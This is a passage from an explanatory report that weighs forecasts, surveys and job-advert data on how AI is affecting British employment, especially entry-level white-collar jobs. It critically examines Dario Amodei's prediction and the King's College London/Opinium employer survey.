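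How quickly new jobs appear also matters. Suppose AI eliminates 100,000 jobs a year, and the economy replaces each year's losses evenly over the following five years. A lost job then takes two and a half years to replace on average, so about 250,000 jobs are missing at any one time, less than 1% of the British workforce. If AI eliminated 200,000 jobs a year and the economy took ten years to replace each year's losses, a million would be missing. The economy eventually replaces every lost job in both cases, but the second could feel like a long recession.

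Economists can also seem to disagree about productivity when they are discussing different things. Egan sees a risk of higher unemployment if AI's productivity gains are smaller than expected. But the forecasting company Oxford Economics argues in *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* that unemployment would soar only if AI produced huge productivity gains and mainly replaced workers. Both can be right. If AI eliminates a large share of jobs and output stays the same, each remaining worker must be producing much more. But for any given number of lost jobs, bigger cost savings mean lower prices and more spending, and so more new jobs. The worst case for workers is AI that is just good enough to replace them but saves their employers little money.

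The Greater London Authority's *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) cites an employer survey in which around 40% of organisations said AI had increased their output, a similar share reported no change and about a fifth reported a decline.

### Forecasts for Britain

In most recent British forecasts, AI eliminates some jobs but doesn't cause mass unemployment. In December 2025 Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, compared the likely displacement of workers to that of the Industrial Revolution but thought mass unemployment unlikely, according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause ‘Mass Unemployment’* (2025). In January, Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) made a similar forecast for the next few years because firms weren't yet replacing workers on a significant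 scale.

These forecasts depend heavily on how much AI will raise productivity. Oxford Economics' *AI dystopia isn’t just around the corner* (March 2026) puts the gain at around 3% over ten years. If firms used all of that gain to cut staff rather than to expand, they could eliminate about 3% of jobs, or roughly a million in Britain. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, is also cautious. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, though the OBR calls the scale and timing highly uncertain.

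Official forecasts do not show the sharp rise in unemployment that an AI shock would cause. COVER (2026), a trade magazine for the insurance industry, reported that in March, the month before the King's survey, the OBR forecast that unemployment would peak at 5.3% in 2026 and fall to 4.1% by 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected 5.5% for 2026 and 5.3% for 2027. Neither is a forecast of AI's effect, but both would be badly wrong if AI caused widespread unemployment in the next few years.

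The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, produced more detailed scenarios in November 2024. In *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, it expects AI to displace between 1 and 3 million jobs, with unemployment rising at first and new demand for workers then offsetting the losses. In the scenario it considered most likely, according to PoliticsHome, nearly 1.5 million workers lose their jobs and redundancies peak at close to 100,000 a year around 2040. New tasks take five years to make up for the losses in that scenario, and ten years in the most damaging one, in which AI displaces 3 million jobs. The think tank's best guess for the peak effect on unemployment was in the "low hundreds of thousands", according to the British Safety Council's *AI could displace 3m UK jobs but losses to be offset*.

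Britain has fewer recent pessimistic forecasts, and the largest figure comes from older work. Egan cites three studies from 2018 to 2024 whose scenarios range from no jobs displaced in the long run to around eight million, nearly a quarter of all British jobs. To keep output unchanged without those eight million workers, the remaining workers would have to produce about 30% more, ten times the gain that Oxford Economics expects over a decade.

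Pessimists can also point to job losses that firms have already reported in a survey by the bank Morgan Stanley. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* reports that British firms in five industries highly exposed to AI, including banking and software, had a net loss of 6% of jobs over 12 months, compared with 5% across all the countries surveyed. Losses on that scale across the whole economy would soon cause widespread unemployment. But Morgan Stanley chose these industries because they were exposed, and people who leave them can find work elsewhere.

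The optimists' weakest assumption is that AI's effects will stay small and gradual. The OBR notes that 30% of businesses reported using AI in September 2026, double the share two years earlier, so adoption is not especially slow. Egan explicitly leaves out more advanced AI, which some economists think could affect jobs more severely. Oxford Economics accepts that AI may be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies, but expects governments and central banks to respond to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates or spending more. That would currently be difficult in Britain, where the OBR put inflation at 3.5% in September 2026 and government debt at 96% of GDP, although a slump in demand would itself bring inflation down.

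The historical argument for optimism also has a gap. Earlier technologies eliminated old tasks, and people moved to new ones that the machines couldn't do. If AI can learn new tasks about as fast as employers invent them, fewer displaced workers will find work this way, and past experience becomes a poor guide. Half of the British public chose an answer that describes this problem, but only as a consequence if AI had already caused widespread job losses. The forecasts above mostly assume that AI will not learn new tasks that fast, and this assumption is the one most worth checking as AI advances.

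## Entry-level jobs: the prediction and the evidence so far

When Opinium asked the public which workers were most at risk from AI, the largest share, 38%, named junior and entry-level workers in professional roles. This compared with 28% for middle managers and experienced professionals, 12% for senior managers, and 5% for skilled manual workers such as plumbers.

Opinium also asked how likely it was that AI would "eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within five years. It described these jobs as typically office-based roles involving professional, managerial or administrative work. A majority of every group thought this was likely.

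| Group | Very likely | Fairly likely | Unlikely | Don't know | Likely, leaving out don't-knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 17% | 39% | 24% | 21% | 71% |
| Young people | 18% | 39% | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| University students | 25% | 38% | 29% | 7% | 68% |
| Workers | 19% | 39% | 25% | 18% | 71% |
| Employers | 19% | 40% | 36% | 5% | 62% |

Employers were slightly more likely than the public to expect this loss (59% to 56%), but only because so few of them answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, employers were the least likely to expect it. Only 37% of employers chose the statement about widespread unemployment, so at least 22% think half of these junior jobs will probably go but did not choose that statement. Losing those jobs would not necessarily cause widespread unemployment, because junior office jobs are a small part of all employment.

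### Amodei's prediction and its revisions

The forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He and others feared that companies would first stop creating jobs and replacing people who left, and later hand existing jobs to AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. If that is right, junior vacancies should fall before redundancies rise, so job adverts are a sensible place to look for early signs.

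Amodei said he wanted governments and companies to prepare. Critics reply that AI companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude, though his prediction could be right or wrong whatever his motive.

According to the title of the King's College London slide, most people "agree with" Amodei's prediction, but the question printed on the slide mentions neither him nor Anthropic and differs from what he said. Amodei said AI *could* do this, and he was talking mainly about the United States, while Opinium asked how likely it was that AI *will* do it and named no country. The five years in the question end in April 2031, while his end in May 2030. Opinium also left out his unemployment forecast, which many people might have found harder to believe.

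Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", but by May he sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox at a press briefing on 5 May. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, total coal consumption went up, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei argued that, similarly, if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much.

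The tenfold figure is simple arithmetic. If AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, each person's output multiplies by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

which is 10 when *s* is 90% and only 2 when it is 50%. But, as with the accountants in the earlier example, all the staff keep their jobs only if demand grows as fast as productivity. Few services could find ten times as many customers in a few years, and Amodei himself added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". The argument is weaker still for junior staff, because the 10% that AI can't do is likely to be the part that takes experience. Lichtenberg gives the example of first-year lawyers who used to spend their time reviewing documents.

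King's notes on its slide that Amodei has updated his view and now suggests that jobs will change to adapt. That was accurate when King's published the results on 19 May, but it was out of date within weeks. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses whatever anyone did, and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He proposed insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses prove large and permanent, a universal basic income. His discussion of jobs does not repeat the figure of one half or the five-year deadline. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which Anthropic released alongside the essay, gives no estimate of how many jobs AI might displace.

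Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was much calmer in July, concluding that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs. His unemployment comparison may also miss some of the people Amodei was worried about, because official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't assigned to any occupation.

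In September Anthropic outlined three scenarios for American jobs. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, says that one in five white-collar jobs could be lost in four years. Because that figure includes senior jobs, it could mean a larger loss than half of entry-level jobs. If a quarter of white-collar jobs were entry-level, for example, losing half of those would mean losing one white-collar job in eight. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reports that Amodei gave a softer version of the original warning in November, saying AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

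The fastest version of the 2025 forecast has failed. American unemployment was 4.2% thirteen months after the interview. The five-year version has almost three and a half years left.

### Half in five years, or a quarter in three

Opinium also asked what proportion of entry-level roles AI would replace over the next three years. It defined these roles as junior positions that need little or no professional experience. Employers answered for their own organisation.

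| Share of entry-level roles replaced in three years | General public | Employers (own organisation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 13% |
| 1–10% | 17% | 29% |
| 11–25% | 31% | 32% |
| 26–50% | 29% | 18% |
| More than half | 15% | 8% |

In total, 44% of the public expect AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, but only 15% expect it to replace more than half. These figures are closer than they seem to the 56% who thought the outcome Amodei predicted was likely. At a steady pace, losing half of the jobs in five years means losing 30% in three (50 × 3 ÷ 5), which belongs in the 26–50% row. The 44% therefore expect roughly Amodei's pace or faster. At least 12% of the public (56 − 44) thought his outcome likely but expected AI to replace a quarter of entry-level roles or fewer in three years. They may expect the losses to speed up, or they may have had different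 jobs in mind, because "entry-level roles" includes work in shops and warehouses.

The three-year question is probably the better guide to what people expect, because choosing a percentage takes a bit more thought than calling a drastic statement "fairly likely". The middle answer among the public was 11–25%, which would be a large change by 2029 but a much slower one than Amodei predicted. However, the answers add up to about 100% without any don't-knows, so some must be guesses.

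Employers were much less worried about their own organisations than about the economy. At least 33% of them (59% − 26%) thought AI likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in general, but did not expect to lose more than a quarter of their own entry-level roles. Some of this difference arises because the question about their own organisations covered a shorter period. The rest resembles the gap between workers' worry about the economy and their worry about their own jobs.

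### How far vacancies have fallen

King's cites two counts of British job adverts, both from June 2025. The job search site Adzuna reported that entry-level vacancies had fallen by 32% since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. King's treats that figure as covering graduate jobs, apprenticeships and junior jobs that need no degree. Another site, Indeed, reported 33% fewer graduate job adverts than a year earlier. The percentages are similar only by coincidence, since Adzuna's covers two and a half years and Indeed's covers one.

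Neither count can show why adverts fell. ChatGPT launched near the end of Britain's post-pandemic hiring boom, so almost any count of vacancies starting then would have fallen, even without AI.

A better test is to compare jobs that AI could affect with jobs that it mostly couldn't, because this removes the effect of anything that hits all jobs equally. The consulting firm McKinsey did this for Britain, according to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026). Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38% in occupations with high exposure to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. If adverts in the high-exposure occupations would also have fallen by 21% without AI, that leaves 17 points of the fall to explain. Those could be due to AI or to anything else that hit office work harder than other work.

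Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's, made a more precise estimate in a 2025 study of British firms and job adverts. He found that adverts fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI. If exposure follows a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than about 84% of occupations. Adverts for such an occupation fell by about 4% compared with an average one, and by about 8% compared with one equally far below the average. Both figures are much smaller than Adzuna's 32%.

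According to a King's slide summarising the study, the largest falls in job adverts were for software engineers, data analysts and IT specialists, and most of the decrease was in junior positions. The slide omits the later recovery. The UK government reports that the fall became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and then deepened, but adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months. The recovery is hard to explain if AI caused the fall, because AI tools kept improving and more firms adopted them.

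Klein Teeselink then worked with Daniel Carey of the AI Objectives Institute to analyse hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries, from before and after ChatGPT's release. Adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

Which tasks AI could do mattered as well as how many. Pay rises when AI takes over the routine part of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, because the remaining work needs more expertise. It falls when AI can do the expert part, as with some junior software engineers, because the job no longer needs scarce skills. A single exposure score doesn't show which part of the job AI can do.

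### Testing the other explanations

Besides AI, Opinium gave the public three main explanations for the fall in vacancies: a weak economy, less well-prepared graduates, and higher employment costs, such as employer National Insurance (a tax on wages). Economists would add interest rates. Each of the main economic explanations implies that the fall began at a different time or affected different jobs.

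| Explanation | When it began | Jobs it should hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | After November 2022 | Office jobs, especially junior ones |
| Higher interest rates | December 2021, with the peak in August 2023 | Technology, finance and professional services |
| Higher employer National Insurance | Announced October 2024, in force April 2025 | Low-paid and part-time jobs |
| Weak economy | No single date | Junior jobs in most industries |

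National Insurance is the easiest to test. In April 2025 the government raised the employers' rate from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the salary at which they start to pay it from £9,100 to £5,000. This added about £800, or 3% of the wage, to the cost of a full-time job at £25,000 a year, and about £630, or 6%, to that of a part-time job at £10,000. The change therefore raised the cost of low-paid work by a larger percentage, whereas Klein Teeselink found that adverts fell in high-salary occupations and did not change significantly in low-salary ones. The fall he found also began in 2023, more than a year before the government announced the tax rise. Employers pay no National Insurance on most workers under 21 or on apprentices under 25.

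So National Insurance can't explain the pattern Klein Teeselink found or a fall in 39 countries, but it may well have contributed to the loss of other first jobs. Hospitality, where AI could do relatively little of the work, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, according to the UK government. National Insurance may also have reduced graduate hiring a little in the year Indeed measured, although a 3% increase in costs is unlikely to have caused a 33% fall by itself.

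The effect of interest rates is much harder to separate from that of AI. The Bank of England raised its rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of the increase. Higher rates especially hurt technology, finance and professional services, where many jobs are exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale argues that higher rates may explain the fall in American hiring better than AI does, since rates began to rise before generative AI tools were publicly available. It also found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions.

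Studying 39 countries doesn't solve this problem, because many central banks raised rates at about the same time. The recovery in British job adverts fits interest rates quite well. If the 20 months run from ChatGPT's release, adverts had recovered by the middle of 2024, and the Bank of England made its first rate cut that August. One coincidence of dates is weak evidence, but AI doesn't explain the recovery as simply.

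A weak economy should also hit junior jobs first, because the easiest way for a nervous employer to save money is to stop recruiting. A fall mostly in junior positions therefore fits both explanations. Comparing occupations removes the effect of a slump only if the slump affects them all equally, but demand for software engineers rises and falls with the economy more than demand for nurses does.

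Two other results from the 39 countries have more than one possible explanation. Adverts fell further where the law makes it harder to dismiss staff. The researchers think firms there were reluctant to hire people whose jobs AI might soon be able to do. If so, AI can reduce hiring before it does any of the work. But employers who can't easily dismiss staff are cautious about hiring in any uncertain period. Adverts also fell less in countries with better digital infrastructure. The researchers suggest that readiness to adopt AI reduces displacement. If AI were simply replacing workers, the best-equipped countries should have lost the most jobs.

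All of these studies measure exposure to AI, not whether a firm has bought and used it. Studies of actual use have found smaller effects. Danish researchers with detailed records on workers and workplaces found that AI adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used it every day. Workplaces that adopted it neither created nor cut jobs at an unusual rate. In Britain, the Institute for the Future of Work surveyed employers for London's AI and Jobs Taskforce. According to the Greater London Authority, the survey found that entry-level hiring was broadly stable, with no clear link between AI adoption and cuts in junior recruitment. Some employers say AI has led them to cut jobs or hiring, but their reports don't show how many junior vacancies there would have been otherwise.

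Too few firms used AI for it to have caused most of the fall that Adzuna measured. In mid-2025 only about one firm in five, and 36% of large firms, used AI or planned to. If all of these firms had halved their junior adverts and the rest had changed nothing, junior adverts would have fallen by about 18% at large firms and by less at smaller ones. AI could have had a larger effect only if the firms using it normally placed a disproportionate share of the adverts, or if other firms advertised less because they expected to adopt it.

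The best evidence that AI has already hurt young workers comes from American payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell by 13% among early-career workers in highly exposed occupations, while it was stable or growing in less exposed ones. In Britain, the number of 16–24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. This is far larger than the effects that Klein Teeselink found, and the UK government warns that nobody can attribute it directly to AI.

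AI has probably reduced hiring somewhat in the most exposed junior jobs, but other causes probably explain most of the fall in British entry-level vacancies up to 2025. The government reached a similar but more cautious view in January, saying the evidence was suggestive but did not prove the cause.

But that is only weak evidence about the next few years. Most of the data come from a period when people used AI mainly as a chatbot. People use AI agents to automate work more often than they use chatbots for it, and the length of the tasks that agents can complete in coding, cybersecurity and research was doubling about every seven months, according to the same assessment. At that pace, the tasks would be nearly three times as long in December 2026 as when the assessment was published. Past hiring can't rule out Amodei's forecast if the technology is changing this fast.

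Linking records of firms' AI use with records of whom they hire would do the most to settle the question. The government has set up an AI and Future of Work Unit, which plans to publish regular indicators and seek better data. But PoliticsHome reports that when an MP asked about AI and employment, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of the potential impact.

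### Young people's jobs in late 2026

By late 2026 the British labour market was weak for young people but fairly stable overall. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4.9%. The Learning and Work Institute's *Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026) reports that 75.4% of working-age people had a job between July and September, up from 75.1% a year earlier. Vacancies were still falling, and many employers remained cautious about hiring.

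Unemployment among 16–24-year-olds reached 16.1% in figures from February 2026 (Elton, 2026, *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*), over three times the national rate. That rate covers only people who are working or looking for work, so it leaves out students who don't want a job. A broader measure counts everyone of that age who is not in education, employment or training. There were 959,000 of them between July and September, or 12.7% of the age group, according to EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026). That was 22,000 fewer than in the previous quarter but 17,000 more than a year earlier.

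These figures are bad, but AI is not the most likely reason. Vigar quotes Helen Gray, the institute's chief economist, who put the number at around a million shortly before the latest count came out. She said it had not been higher since 2013, when there was no generative AI. Gray also points to hospitality and retail, which lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Many young people get their first job in these industries, doing work such as waiting tables that is not white-collar.

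The totals could nevertheless hide a problem for graduates. A graduate who can't find an office job may take one in a café or start a master's degree, and the official count would show no change. Adverts for graduate jobs would be a better early sign, but the 33% fall reported by Indeed is now almost eighteen months old. The Greater London Authority warns that employers may also leave junior posts unfilled or ask applicants for more experience, neither of which counts as a redundancy.

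### What the public thinks caused the fall

Opinium asked people what had happened to advertised entry-level vacancies since 2022. Some 48% of the public said they had decreased, 12% said they had stayed roughly the same, 9% said they had increased and 31% didn't know. So 70% of those who gave an answer got the direction right (48 ÷ 69). Fewer got the size right, with only 21% choosing a decrease of around 30%, close to Adzuna's figure.

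Opinium also told respondents that vacancies had fallen by around a third and asked what had contributed most.

- A combination of all the causes listed: 31%
- Rising employment costs, such as National Insurance: 20%
- A weak economy: 16%
- AI tools replacing junior employees: 10%
- Graduates being less prepared for work: 5%

The 31% who chose the combination also gave AI some of the blame, so about four in ten people thought it had played a part. The public's view of the past, that AI contributed but was probably not the main cause, is therefore quite close to the research. More people blamed National Insurance than the dates justify, since most of the period Adzuna measured came before the tax rise.

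People can blame something else for the job losses so far and still expect AI to cause the next ones. Only 10% of the public named AI as the main cause of the fall since 2022, but 56% thought it likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2031. Most of that 56% must therefore expect a sharp change, and they can't be basing that on what they think has already happened.

### Why 70% "exposed" does not mean 70% at risk

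King's asked people what share of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The median guess was 35% among the public and 40% among workers, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates around 70%. King's gives the IMF's estimate too much authority by labelling it "Reality" and concluding that people underestimate the impact of AI.

The IMF used an index that researchers created in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The index matches what AI applications can do to the human abilities each occupation needs, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in the job. The UK government points out that nobody has extensively tested such indices against what later happened to jobs.

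The IMF also judged how likely AI is to help people in exposed jobs instead of replacing them, which it calls complementarity. This depends on how much responsibility a worker has for other people, how critical the job's decisions are and how serious a mistake would be. Judges have high complementarity, because AI could draft a ruling but few societies would let it decide the case alone.

| | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to replace | Low exposure |
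|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

Britain's exposure is above average only because it has more jobs that AI is likely to help with. Its share of workers in the riskier group is the same as the average for advanced economies, and only two percentage points higher than in the United States.

Other definitions of exposure give very different totals. The Greater London Authority estimates that 38% of UK workers are in roles where generative AI could automate a significant share of the tasks. According to City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*, government analysis estimates that current AI could automate between 10% and 30% of jobs. Klein Teeselink counted tasks instead of workers and found that AI could do about 74% of tasks.

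Even a perfect measure of exposure would not be enough to predict job losses. The Greater London Authority (2026) wrote in its earlier study of London's workforce: "High exposure does not automatically mean job losses". For jobs to be lost, an employer has to adopt the technology, make it work reliably and then decide to employ fewer people instead of producing more. The remaining work has to be easy to share out. Suppose AI can do 40% of a payroll clerk's tasks. A company with ten clerks could manage with six, but a company with one clerk still needs that clerk for the other 60%.

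Many respondents may have ignored the words "or enhance" and thought only about jobs that AI could take over. If so, their guess of 35% is close to the 32% of workers whom the IMF places in the riskier group.

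## What employers say they have already done

Opinium asked employers whether they had already made any roles redundant or reduced hiring "specifically because of" AI. Only the 460 employers who use AI answered the question, and 101 of them (22%) said yes. King's College London presents this as "a fifth" of employers, which is also right for the full sample, since 101 is 20% of all 506 employers. However, its chart labels the 460 who answered as "all employers".

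The question combines redundancies with reduced hiring, sets no time period and doesn't cover how many jobs were affected. A firm that dismissed 500 people in March and a firm that left one vacancy unfilled in 2024 would both have answered yes. The next slide goes too far in describing the 101 as employers who have "reduced headcount", because a growing firm can hire fewer people than it planned and still end the year with more staff.

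| Size of organisation | Employers using AI | Cut jobs or hiring because of AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (11–49 staff) | 88 | 9% | ±6 points |
| Medium (50–249) | 194 | 24% | ±6 points |
| Large (250–999) | 94 | 29% | ±9 points |
| Corporate (1,000 or more) | 84 | 23% | ±9 points |

The likelihood of cuts rises sharply only from small firms to the rest, though the slide describes a sharp rise with size. The 20-point gap between small and large firms is well outside its margin of error of about 11 points, but chance could explain all the differences among the three bigger groups.

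The sample has too few small firms, which raises the overall figure. In the three bigger groups combined, 25% had made cuts. If four in five AI-using businesses were small, about 12% of all AI-using businesses would have made cuts (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 25). The typical employer is therefore less likely to have cut jobs or hiring than the headline figure suggests, although bigger firms employ more people, so their decisions affect more workers.

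Opinium then asked the 101 employers about the main effect of the cuts. Of these, 33% said efficiency had improved with no significant downsides, and 32% said it had improved but with problems such as skills gaps, lower morale or the loss of knowledge about how the organisation works. Another 18% had noticed little effect, 12% said the cuts had created more problems than they solved, and 6% thought it was too early to say. In total, 44% reported problems, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The true share may be higher, since many of these managers were probably judging their own decisions.

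Most employers don't see replacement as the main thing AI does. Asked about its effect on jobs in their organisation so far, 56% said it was mainly assisting workers and 12% said it was mainly replacing them. (An earlier slide gives these figures as 54% and 15%.)

### Why employers and workers disagree about productivity

Among employers who use AI, 86% reported productivity improvements, and about half of those called the improvements significant. Only 33% of workers who use AI said it makes them better at their job, while 47% said it makes no difference and 11% said it makes them worse.

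Both groups could be right, because Opinium asked them different questions. Employers could say yes if they had seen any improvement anywhere in the organisation, including time saved or lower costs. Workers judged how good they were at their job. Someone who uses AI to write a weekly report in one hour instead of three may not feel any better at the job.

An employer also answers survey questions on behalf of a whole organisation. Suppose that in every firm, 30 out of 100 people work faster with AI and the other 70 notice no difference. Every employer could then truthfully report an improvement, even though 70% of workers would report none.

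The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, asked employers a question closer to the one Opinium asked workers. Its *Labour Market Outlook* (2026), published in the autumn, surveyed more than 2,000 employers. Of those using AI, 62% said it had improved job performance, but most of them (52%) said only by a little. The 62% is roughly halfway between the 86% and the 33%, so the wording could account for about half of the gap, though the two surveys used different samples.

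Some of the rest may come from senior managers generalising from their own experience of AI. Focaldata's *Workforce AI Tracker* (2026), which the polling company runs with the Financial Times, found that use in the UK and the United States was highest among senior and better-paid staff. Many senior managers also chose to buy the tools, which makes it awkward for them to say that the tools don't work.

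Other surveys of firms have produced lower figures than the 86%. In the London Taskforce's survey, only about 40% of firms reported higher output. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) cites separate research in which most firms reported no measurable productivity gain from AI so far. The 86% is good evidence that managers are pleased with AI, but much weaker evidence that it has raised their firms' output.

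Opinium asked the 396 employers who reported improvements what they had done as a result. The most common answers were investing in more technology (41%), letting staff focus on higher-value work (40%) and improving products or services (37%). Only 26% had reinvested in growth or new projects, and 15% had cut prices. Those two responses matter most for jobs because they are the most likely to bring in new customers. The slide did not list employing fewer people as an answer.

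### Other surveys of employers

In other British surveys, far fewer employers have already cut staff because of AI, but many expect to. Bharier and colleagues analysed 672 responses to a British Chambers of Commerce survey, mostly from small and medium-sized firms. The accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed finance chiefs at large companies, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026).

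| Survey | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | April | 460 employers using AI | 22% had cut jobs or hiring |
| ONS | June | Businesses using AI | Just under 7% of medium-sized firms had fewer staff, and a smaller share of other firms |
| Bharier and colleagues | January–February | 363 firms using AI | About 6% had fewer staff |
| CIPD | Autumn | Over 2,000 employers | 21% expected fewer staff within a year, 61% no difference |
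| Focaldata | February–March | UK managers | 25% expected fewer staff within a year, 16% more |
| Deloitte | October | Finance chiefs | 52% expected to cut staff |

The surveys of past cuts found similar results for small firms. Given its margin of 6 points, the King's figure of 9% for small employers is close to the other two results. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*, a University of Essex press release about the Chambers of Commerce survey, likewise reports that AI had not changed the size of the workforce at 95% of the small and medium-sized firms using it. The results differ for firms with 50 or more staff, where Opinium found 25% and the ONS found less than 7%.

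Part of that gap must come from the difference in questions, since the ONS asked only about headcount and Opinium also asked about reduced hiring. The ONS survey also leaves out finance and insurance, where many jobs are exposed to AI, so its figure may be a little low.

The employers in the King's survey may also be unusual. Of these, 92% use AI, compared with 35% of businesses with ten or more staff in the ONS survey and 49% of those with 250 or more. The ONS points out that surveys of senior executives generally give higher figures for AI use, because executives take a broad view of the firm. Opinium also showed respondents a list of eleven areas where they might use AI, and ticking one was enough to count as a user. But counting light users should reduce the share who have made cuts, because firms that barely use AI have little reason to make any. If anything, the sample seems to contain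 too many enthusiastic adopters.

The best estimate is therefore that about 6% or 7% of British firms using AI have fewer staff because of it. Nobody has a good figure for how many have only reduced hiring. The low estimate is unsurprising, since only 10% of the AI-using businesses in the ONS survey said they used AI extensively.

More employers expect AI to cut jobs, but their expectations may not be reliable. In autumn 2025, 17% of employers told the CIPD that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, and a quarter of those expected to lose more than a tenth of their staff. About nine months later, the ONS found the much smaller shares in the table. The surveys differ, so the comparison is only a rough check on the forecast, but it is a reason to doubt that half of large companies will cut staff by next autumn.

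### Do firms blame AI for other cuts?

In January, Oxford Economics suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors would rather hear that a company has adopted AI than that it hired too many people.

Employers also had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. Some told the Decision Maker Panel, a regular business survey published by the Bank of England, that they had reduced employment because of the rise in employer National Insurance. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) links slower recruitment to employment costs, new legislation and economic uncertainty as well as to AI.

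In the King's survey, 64% of employers said investors, shareholders or senior leaders encourage them to use AI, and 9% said these people discourage it. The share reporting encouragement rises from 51% of small employers to 71% of those with 250 or more staff.

But a survey answer is unlikely to impress investors, so firms have less reason to blame AI for job cuts in a survey than in a company announcement. The Chambers of Commerce survey also suggests that AI was not just an excuse for most of these cuts. Any firm whose staff use ChatGPT could blame AI for job losses, but only 3% of firms with such generic tools said AI had reduced their workforce, compared with about a fifth of firms with bespoke AI systems designed for their own operations. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the firms' size, sector and finances. Only 65 firms had bespoke systems, and a firm that is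 already planning to reorganise may be more likely to commission one. Still, firms reported cuts mainly where AI was most likely to be doing the work. The CIPD survey found a similar pattern in expectations, with 44% of employers with deeply integrated AI expecting it to reduce headcount, compared with 25% of all employers using AI.

A fifth of employers could truthfully report cuts while the national figures hardly moved. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) reports that redundancies in Britain and the United States were not unusually high in August, and that productivity was not accelerating as it should if firms were automating large numbers of jobs. This is good evidence against mass replacement, but it is compatible with many small cuts. The same article reports that executives in the United States and Europe expect AI to reduce headcount by just 0.7%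 over three years. If all firms were the same size and a fifth of them each cut 3.5% of their staff, total employment would fall by 0.7% (0.2 × 3.5).

Many cuts probably have more than one cause. Higher National Insurance gives a firm a reason to save on staff, and AI may let it do so without losing output, so a manager could honestly give either explanation. Opinium could ask employers whether they would have made the same cuts if AI had not been available.

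### Future redundancies and the supply of senior staff

Opinium asked all 506 employers how they would approach the decision if AI meant they needed fewer staff. 30% said they would see it as a straightforward business decision, and 20% as a positive step for efficiency. 28% said they would find it uncomfortable but accept it if necessary, and 17% said they would find it very difficult and try to avoid redundancies.

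Half of employers would find such redundancies straightforward or positive, a finding King's College London stresses, while 45% would find the decision uncomfortable or very difficult. The five-point difference could easily be chance. The low share who would try to avoid redundancies is more striking, but the question was hypothetical, and none of the answers included moving people to other work or not replacing those who leave.

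Employers that offer training may still plan to cut jobs. Bharier and colleagues found that 14% of firms planning AI-related training expected to reduce headcount, compared with 4% of firms not planning such training.

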